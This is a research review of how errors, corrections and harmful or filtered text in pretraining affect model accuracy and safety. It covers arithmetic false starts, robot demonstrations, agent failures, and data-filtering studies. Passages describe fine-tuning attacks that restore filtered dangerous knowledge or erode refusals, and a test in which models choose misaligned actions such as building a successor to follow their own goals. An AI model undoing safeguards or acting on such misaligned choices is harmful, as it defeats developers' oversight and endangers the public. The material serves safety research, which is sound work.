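In the most direct experiment so far, small models pretrained on solutions that contained mistakes and retractions solved more problems than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. Attempts to teach models to correct mistakes later, by fine-tuning, have mostly failed. Work on robots and software agents suggests that mistakes are most useful when they are marked as mistakes and resemble the ones the agent would make itself.

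### False starts in arithmetic

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, from the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's work on junk biographies. A program generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The hard part is ordering the steps, because a model can compute a quantity only after computing everything it depends on. The most common mistake, which GPT-4 also made, is to start on a quantity too early.

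The researchers inserted this mistake on purpose. Before each correct step, the program added a false start with a fixed probability. A false start consists of the name of a quantity that cannot be computed yet and a special token that marks it as retracted. After each false start, the program could add another with the same probability, so a rate of 50% gives an average of one false start per correct step. Here is one solution at that rate, in simplified wording. The problem is to find how many backpacks Central High has.

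1. Daypacks in each dance studio: 17
2. Daypacks in each film studio: (retracted)
3. Messenger bags in each film studio: 13
4. Classrooms at Central High: (retracted)
5. Backpacks at Central High: (retracted)
6. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7
7. Daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9
8. Dance studios at Riverview High: (retracted)
9. Backpacks of both kinds in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
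10. Dance studios at Riverview High: (retracted)
11. Backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 16

Line 2 is a false start because the number of daypacks in a film studio depends on the results of lines 3 and 6.

All the models had the 12-layer GPT-2 design and trained on the same number of tokens. Retractions use up tokens, so the models whose data included them trained on fewer problems. Training problems needed up to 15 operations in an easier set and 21 in a harder one. The tests included longer problems, with up to 23 operations for the easier set and 32 for the harder one, and a solution counted as right only if every step was correct.

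| False-start rate in pretraining | Average over all tests | 23-operation problems in one set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The average failure rate fell from 8.2% to 2.5%. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs with two ways of choosing the output, which probably understates the failure rate in every row by a similar amount.

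### Why the models did not copy the mistakes

Models trained with false starts at a rate of 20% made fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem, even on long problems. At a rate of 50%, they made two to four.

The reason is probably the same one that makes scattered errors fairly harmless elsewhere, which is that each particular error is less likely than a correct step. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute at some point and eight are not. With a false-start rate of 50%, each ready quantity has a probability of 25% and each of the others about 6%, so a model that picks the likeliest continuation still makes a correct step.

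Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the false starts out of the loss, so the model still read them but wasn't trained to predict them. This made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 97.7% at the 50% rate, compared with 97.5% when the false starts counted. It did reduce retractions at that rate. The models also computed hardly any unnecessary quantities in their solutions.

### Can a flawless start be repaired later?

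The experiment also tested whether a model pretrained on error-free data could learn error correction afterwards, and the results depended on how much retraining the model got.

The model pretrained on correct solutions had some ability to detect errors. The researchers changed the model only slightly and trained a small classifier on its internal state to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute. The classifier was right 99% of the time overall, but it caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. It needed labelled examples of both ready and unready quantities, which is consistent with Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

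Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. When the classifier flagged a step, the researchers sent the model back to the previous sentence to try again, up to ten times per solution. On 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. A retry relies on chance to produce a better step, and a model that has misjudged which quantity is ready to compute may make the same mistake again.

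The researchers then trained this model further on solutions with a 20% false-start rate. For light fine-tuning, they used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. For full fine-tuning, they updated every parameter.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on corrections | 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on settings |
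| Corrections from the start | 96.2% |
| Correct solutions, then full fine-tuning on corrections | 96.9% |

Light fine-tuning gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, even though it used 50% to 100% as many tokens as pretraining. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining, so the model in the last row had twice as much training as the one above it. When the researchers instead trained a model on corrections for that doubled length, it did about as well.

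This comparison tests the strict claim unusually closely, because one model trained on validated, flawless solutions before seeing any mistakes, while the other saw mistakes throughout. Starting with flawless solutions did no lasting harm but gave no significant advantage. A developer who stopped after training on the flawless solutions, or added only light fine-tuning, would have the less accurate model. The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one small design, and the puzzles involve no tools, users or irreversible actions.

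### When the marked mistakes are not mistakes

Real text doesn't come with a program that can identify wrong steps, so Ye and colleagues also tried a cruder method. They took a quantity from a later step in the correct solution and inserted it earlier as a false start. This requires no understanding of the problem, but some of these quantities could already have been computed at that point, so the data sometimes include retractions of correct steps.

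| False-start rate | Real false starts | Crude false starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

Training on crude false starts worked as well as training on real ones at low rates, but at a 50% rate it was far worse than error-free training. The researchers do not explain why. The model may have learned to retract correct steps, since models trained on crude false starts retracted steps more often than those trained on real ones.

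Another recipe picked any quantity that the problem mentioned and the solution had not yet reached. It gave at most 93.5%, and 88.9% at the 50% rate. So imperfect mistakes can help in small amounts, but at high rates accurate marking matters a great deal.

This result counts against error-free content but supports formal validation. To make a real false start, the program had to verify that the quantity was not ready, so it checked the wrong steps as carefully as the right ones. A formal checker could accept a solution with mistakes as long as a retraction follows each one. The resulting data set would be fully validated but contain many errors, so a developer can require validation without requiring error-free content, even though the strict claim combines the two.

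### Corrections in ordinary language

No later study appears to have repeated the pretraining comparison with ordinary text. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their generated problems would directly improve a commercial model. The closest follow-ups used fine-tuning, and their results have been poor.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and fine-tuned several models to recognise and correct them, excluding the errors from the loss. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple generated tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. The researchers attribute much of the failure to the difference between the inserted errors and the models' own. This difference hurt performance even when the inserted errors covered the models' own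 errors well.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small pilot in which training on verified corrections worked less well than standard training. A teacher model that could see the solution wrote corrections to faulty partial answers, and the researchers kept only those that a verifier accepted. After training, the student model was better at predicting such corrections, but it solved fewer problems from a faulty starting point than a student given the standard version of the same training. The pilot is weak evidence on its own because it had only 20 to 25 test questions, the original model already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly, and the corrections replaced other training instead of adding to it.

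Pretraining seems to teach some self-correction even without special data. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI planted errors in worked solutions and tested models at successive points in pretraining. The ability to reach the right answer despite the errors appeared early and improved steadily. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens showed it on all six tasks. Forum posts, replies to wrong answers and transcripts of speech contain corrections and are a plausible source of the skill, although Ye and colleagues had suspected that the web contains few immediate corrections because writers delete their mistakes before publishing.

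A model can have the ability to correct its mistakes but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often ordinary chatbots and reasoning models recover from an error in their own partly written answers. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error.

| Model | Ordinary version | Ordinary version after "Wait" | Reasoning version |
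|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding one word closed most of the gap without extra training, so these models could evidently correct errors but rarely started to. The paper attributes part of the reasoning models' advantage to training on sequences of errors and corrections.

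The size of the problem varies with the test. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), two ordinary models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered from planted errors about as well as one of the reasoning models on one set of competition mathematics problems. But every model except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy when its reasoning contained a planted error.

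Ye and colleagues concluded in 2024 that pretraining should include correction data, and advised strongly against leaving self-correction to fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has since made that advice partly outdated. Wu and colleagues describe it as the dominant way to produce self-correction. The model learns from its own attempts, so it practises on the errors it tends to make. But developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models already pretrained on a great deal of messy text. It is unknown whether it would work as well after pretraining on error-free data.

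### Disturbing the demonstrator

Robotics researchers reached a similar view about matching errors much earlier. With DAgger, a physical robot may have to make dangerous mistakes before the expert can show how to correct them. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) instead added noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations.

In one method, a person steers the robot while software adds small random errors to the controls, and the person has to keep correcting for them. The recordings therefore include recoveries as well as smooth operation. The robot trains on the actions the person intended, so it does not learn to copy the added errors.

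The disturbance should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows in advance. DART therefore works in rounds. It trains a robot on the demonstrations so far and compares the robot's choices with the person's in the same situations. For a single control such as steering, the variance of the next disturbance is

σ² = average of (robot's action − person's action)²,

rescaled to match a guess about how large the final robot's errors will be. If the robot's steering is typically off by two degrees, the software disturbs the person's steering by about two degrees in the next round.

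*Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) applied this to a robot that grasps and pulls a sheet. The researchers collected ten demonstrations without any disturbance and used them to estimate the robot's errors and decide which mistakes to add. The robot had more trouble predicting where to grasp horizontally, so they made the disturbance larger in that direction.

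In Laskey and colleagues' main physical test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and grasp one behind them. The robot performed 62% better on average when trained on disturbed demonstrations than on ordinary ones. In a simulated humanoid walking task, DART's disturbances lowered the expert's score during data collection by only 5%, while the robots that collected data for DAgger scored 80% below the expert. DART also took as little as a third of DAgger's computing time.

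In their analysis, disturbances bring no improvement over flawless demonstrations if the robot can represent the expert's behaviour perfectly and has enough data. The researchers consider these conditions unlikely in practice. The conditions are more plausible for a narrow task with a few discrete actions than for an agent that must handle whatever its users send.

### Robots that train on poor demonstrations

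Developers of larger robot models have adopted a similar idea without deliberately adding errors. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The developers started with a model pretrained on web images and text, then trained it on more than 10,000 hours of mixed-quality robot data covering 68 tasks and seven types of robot. Finally, they fine-tuned it on curated demonstrations of particular tasks, using from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest.

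Training on varied data first and curated data second is the opposite of a clean start. The stated reason is that the varied data include recoveries from mistakes, which good demonstrations rarely contain. The curated data then teach a fluent way of doing the task.

The developers compared the full recipe with one trained only on the curated data. On tasks such as folding laundry, clearing a table and packing eggs, the full recipe generally did better, with especially large gains on hard tasks. On a separate set of simpler tasks, the model with robot pretraining sometimes did twice as well as the one without it. But robot pretraining added a huge amount of data and variety as well as imperfection. The experiment would need a third model, trained on an equally large and varied set of flawless demonstrations, to show that the mistakes themselves were useful. Each task also had only ten trials.

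The successor model, *π0.5* (2025), kept the same order. After a broader pretraining stage, its developers limited the robot data for the last stage to successful attempts below a fixed length. The length limit removes attempts that succeeded only after a lot of fumbling.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) went further in *π0.7*, training on failures, poor demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. People rated each attempt's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained a mistake. The developers also recorded how long each attempt took. The model received these labels with its instructions during training, though the developers sometimes left them out so that it could also work without them. When running the trained model, they always asked for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest attempts.

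Their experiment on folding shirts and shorts shows how much the labels matter. They ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, both with and without labels. As they added worse data, performance kept improving with labels but could fall without them.

The advocate of clean data is therefore right about unlabelled demonstrations in this case, because a model that imitates everything averages good and bad technique. Filtering out the poor demonstrations prevents that, but it also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. Labels let the model use the poor demonstrations without copying their faults. The special token that marked useful biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments worked similarly.

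The folding experiment concerns slow or untidy demonstrations more than outright failures. In other tests, removing all recordings of earlier models made π0.7 worse on every task. But those recordings included successful work by specialised models trained with reinforcement learning, and Ai and colleagues describe π0.7 as inheriting some of those models' skill. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from failures.

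Parts of a failed attempt can also be worth discarding. *WorldGuide* (2026), which presents a method for training robots on successes and failures, found that robots often retry in long loops after something goes wrong. These recordings are repetitive and can interfere with training. The method cuts each failed attempt shortly after the point of failure and compares it with the most similar moment in a successful attempt at the same task. This keeps the boundary between success and failure in the data and removes most of the retries.

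### Failed attempts by software agents

Developers often train a language agent on a stronger model's attempts at tasks, keeping only the attempts that pass a test. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) examines training on failed attempts. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to do tasks by typing commands into a computer. The table gives the average share of test tasks that each model completed.

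| Attempts used for fine-tuning | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successful, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 8,100 successful, by Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| 8,100 successful, by GLM-5 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| 8,100 successful, by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 2,500 failed, by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

The 32-billion-parameter model learned about as much from 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 as from 8,100 successful ones by Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that eventually fails may still explore sensibly, run useful commands and check its results, and a capable model trained on its attempts can learn those habits.

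In the table, both models scored higher when trained on successful attempts than on failed ones from the same teacher. But there were more than three times as many successful attempts, so the effects of success and quantity can't be separated. The smaller model did worse with failures than with any set of successes, perhaps because it was less able to tell good habits from bad decisions.

Failures can also mislead an agent that reads about them while it works. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) describes a method that summarises past attempts and gives the summaries to the agent as advice, without changing its parameters. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent did modestly better with advice from successful attempts alone than with advice from both successful and failed ones. The researchers suspect that the failed attempts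 contributed misleading sequences of actions. The agent still did better with advice from both than with no advice.

Several newer methods therefore change what the agent learns from a failure:

- **Predicting consequences.** *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trains a separate model to predict what will follow from an action. Its pilot study used 2,124 attempts at simulated science tasks and 1,941 at web tasks, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Failed attempts are useful here because the model has to know what bad actions lead to, and some versions explicitly mark each outcome as a success or failure.
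- **Adding recoveries.** *PALADIN* (2025) takes recorded attempts and inserts tool failures of seven kinds, such as timeouts and malformed output. It cuts the recording at the failure and has GPT-5 write a recovery. This produced more than 50,000 examples.
- **Writing new exercises.** *SENTINEL* (2026) looks for recurring errors in an agent's own failed attempts, generates new tasks that target them, and trains the agent on those tasks with reinforcement learning. It then repeats the process with the improved agent.

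None of these methods has the agent copy a failure as if it were a success. They depend on a judgement about what went wrong, which may be unreliable. In *PALADIN*, for example, a language model supplies the recoveries, whereas Ye and colleagues had a program that could verify every correction.

A failed attempt can sometimes be turned into a good demonstration by changing only its goal. Suppose a user asks for a hotel under $100 with a pool, and the agent books one for $90 without a pool. The attempt failed, but it would be a good demonstration of how to book a hotel under $100. *AgentHER* (2026) rewrites the goals of failed attempts like this one. It accepts a new goal only if the recorded observations support it and two language models independently judge the attempt a success. A checker that compared the attempt with the original request would have rejected it, although every step was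 correct for the new goal.

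## Does removing undesirable text from pretraining make behaviour safer?

Some text, such as racist abuse or instructions for making weapons, seems worth removing even if a model could learn a lot from it. In AI safety research, "clean" text usually means text without such harmful content, rather than formally valid text.

Experiments with harmful text are still relevant to the strict claim because they test whether leaving something out of pretraining produces reliable conduct. They also come closer to measuring conduct than most studies of noise or errors. Several research groups have pretrained matched models with and without a particular kind of text, given them the same post-training and then tested how they behaved. Removing the text worked well for keeping specific dangerous facts out of the models, but much less well for preventing bad conduct.

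### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they first used another language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the web text. A less strict version, which they used only in midtraining, ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them.

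The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall.

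The filtered models also resisted tampering. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added in post-training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

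O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators over $200,000.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect:

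(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Scores on harmless subjects, including chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, so it is unclear how much a similar filter would reduce that knowledge in a more capable model.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in testing but badly in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best of their classifiers at telling harmful documents from harmless ones in a test set written by language models. But when they added it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the model pretrained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

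### How the knowledge can come back

An agent that searches the web can look up what its developers left out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences stopped an attack that both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text.

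This weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that if a filter removes every harmful document, the finished model's parameters contain no information about those particular documents. It also shows that this puts no limit on how easily the model could learn the harmful task later. Skills learned from safe text may already provide most of what the task requires. In one experiment, a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on new training examples after 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered model. Rescaling some of the filtered model's parameters, with no extra data, raised its accuracy to 69.3%. These figures measure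 how fast the models learned the training examples, not how much they understood.

Image generators are a clearer case of harmful output from harmless data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained without any unsafe images still produced some. With a text-reading component designed for safety, 9.6% of outputs were unsafe. The rate was 23.1% in a test that used real training images instead of synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to combine harmless elements into something harmful. Young had a similar worry about combining information from the chemistry textbook and the hardware catalogue.

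### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added abusive text instead of removing it. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus a share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, that ranged from 0% to 25%. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a shortage of it could not explain any harm.

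An automatic rater then scored the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and preference training. Steering finds a pattern of internal activity associated with toxicity and pushes the model away from it as it writes. Preference training uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind to favour.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no forum text | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Held-out loss, no forum text | Held-out loss, 10% forum text |
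|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The forum text made the model more toxic before treatment, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% forum text and rose at higher shares, but it stayed below the clean model's level.

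Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison uses settings with a similar loss. Medium steering of the forum model gave a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while strong steering of the clean model gave a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8. But on another set of prompts, toxicity at the same settings was 14.3 for the forum model and 13.3 for the clean model, so the forum text gave no advantage. With weak steering, forum text still lowered toxicity on those prompts, from 24.8 to 20.1.

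The forum text did little harm to general ability. Held-out loss rose by only 0.02 when forum text made up 10% of the training data, and a moderate amount of it improved scores on the MMLU exam. But models with more forum text also trained on more tokens in total, which may have helped them.

The researchers' explanation concerns how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions to store them in, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as

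Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length one. The overlap is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is only 4 units.

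In a tiny model that stored 12 patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and their overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. By the same reasoning, if a model is trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity may overlap more with those of other concepts, so steering it away from toxicity would disrupt more of its other behaviour.

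The evidence from the full-size models is weaker. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% forum text than with none. But more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers, and steering uses only 30 heads. The explanation also does not account for why steering worked less well above 10% forum text.

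### Stories about well-behaved machines

Much writing about AI describes machines that deceive or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They used the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others like it. For one, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, cutting about 9% of the web text. For the other two, they kept all the text and added artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of documents, an AI behaves badly in a high-stakes situation. In the other, it behaves well and the document explains why it avoided the alternative.

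The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether the successor should follow the developers' goals or its own. The researchers had written documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them so that they could test whether the effects would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

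| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing undesirable text from pretraining made behaviour safer, but adding good examples to the unfiltered text helped far more. Doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to the textbook questions.

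The models then went through identical post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples. This gives some support to the premise that early learning lasts, although the models had learned good conduct rather than formal validity.

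Surprisingly, the model given misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model, though more than the model given aligned examples. Tice and colleagues suggest the same reason as Li and colleagues, that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. Tice's team trained each model only once, so the result may also be partly due to chance. But when they added misaligned examples only late in pretraining, the harm persisted through post-training.

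The good examples modestly lowered the average score on seven general tests, from 49% to 45% when the examples were present throughout pretraining and to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Scores fell most on school science questions, from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%.

### What a two-choice question can measure

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% are close to chance. They are weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model favour misaligned choices, because a small model may not understand the dilemma. The 9% rate is harder to explain this way, because the model must distinguish between the options to choose the aligned one so often.

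But recognising the right action in a list of two is easier than acting well, and an agent at work rarely gets such a list. It has to notice for itself, often after many routine steps, that a task raises a question about how it should behave, and then keep to its decision. A model might learn from the added documents that AI characters choose the responsible-sounding option, but not apply this when it deletes files or spends money.

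The textbook questions only partly address this concern. They cover situations without matching documents, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same format as the other questions, and all the models had practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would require tools and long tasks, which their models could not handle. The aligned examples did not prevent the broad misconduct that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can cause.

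### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful pages while changing how the pages present it. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the milder ones, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why a photograph of a lynching is so painful. The model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into essays on why such requests are wrong.

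The researchers pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave them all the same post-training, which included safety examples. After this, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
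|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |

The model trained on the cleanest data was the least safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to harmful patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The safest pages probably also covered fewer subjects, which could have made the model worse in other ways. It is less surprising that the refusals helped, since they show almost exactly the behaviour that scores well on the test.

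They also labelled harmful pages by inserting a special warning token at 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, the software considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token. Compliance fell to about 8% with this method and the rewritten data, but was about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to learn a more durable association between harmful text and the token when labelling starts in pretraining.

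O'Brien and colleagues later tested variants of these models and found less benefit. The filtered models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting further training, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still elicit bad behaviour from them. Another limitation of labels, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the model still learns the harmful knowledge, so someone may find a way to extract it.

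### When should the safety text arrive?

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten text from the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when such text was introduced. Three models had rewritten pages and refusals added to their safe pages after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. This is one of the closest tests of a clean start followed by wider exposure, although the added material was rewritten pages and refusals rather than raw harmful pages.

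Before post-training, the model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe when it generated text in the ordinary way. The safest models began with safe pages and switched to data that included the labelled text after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After post-training and fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% gave the best result. When the software used the warning token to choose continuations, including the labelled text from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the token meant.

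Training on only clean text may therefore help for a short period at the start, but not throughout. However, models that started on safety text earlier also saw more of it in total, which could explain some of the difference. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter as well, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Average scores for general ability differed little, ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%. On a trivia test, though, the model trained on only safe pages scored 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for the one that had the rewritten pages from the start. Rewriting pages evidently preserved some facts that were lost when pages were removed.

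There is also evidence that safety text should be present at the end of the run. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of the run, gave most of the benefit with about a tenth as many artificial documents. Even adding them in a final stage of 1 billion tokens worked well. After post-training, 15.2% of that model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout.

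In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied the last stage of pretraining. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, then went through the same fine-tuning, after which the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training on ordinary, harmless data then made all of them refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy given extra web text and by 24.0 for the copy given extra safety text.

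The kind of safety text seems to matter. The text that helped contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts, so it resembled the error-correction data that helped with arithmetic. Filtered web text, mathematics, educational text, and writing about values and how AI should behave gave little or no protection.

The protection also depended on the safety text coming last, as shown by a separate comparison of two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The protection almost disappeared when the final stretch of safety text was only a few hundredths of a per cent of all earlier training. To match the 1% share in the main experiment, a developer with 4 trillion tokens of earlier text would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text.

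These findings on timing are compatible. Sam and colleagues kept safety text in the mix until the end of pretraining for every model that received it, so their result concerns when to start adding it rather than when to stop. None of the three groups found that a model can train on clean text early and then do without further guidance.

### Removal, labels or good examples?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text can keep a model from learning specific knowledge but not from developing tendencies. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them cannot easily work it out. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model trained without abusive pages can still put an insult together from ordinary words, and it may be worse at recognising when it has done so. This hypothesis fits most of the results, but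 it rests on comparing studies with different models, filters and tests. The drop from 45% to 31% in Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that removal can sometimes affect tendencies too.

Adding good examples is the most promising method for improving conduct, but it does not remove facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar for knowledge by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology. They expected the documents to make the filtered models even harder to retrain, but the documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps by teaching them enough vocabulary to guess well.

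Labels are useful when a model needs to recognise harmful material without imitating it, but someone who controls the software that runs the model can switch this protection off. Labelling, like removal, also requires a classifier to find the harmful text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that whether a document is harmful depends on context and is harder to judge across the web's many languages.

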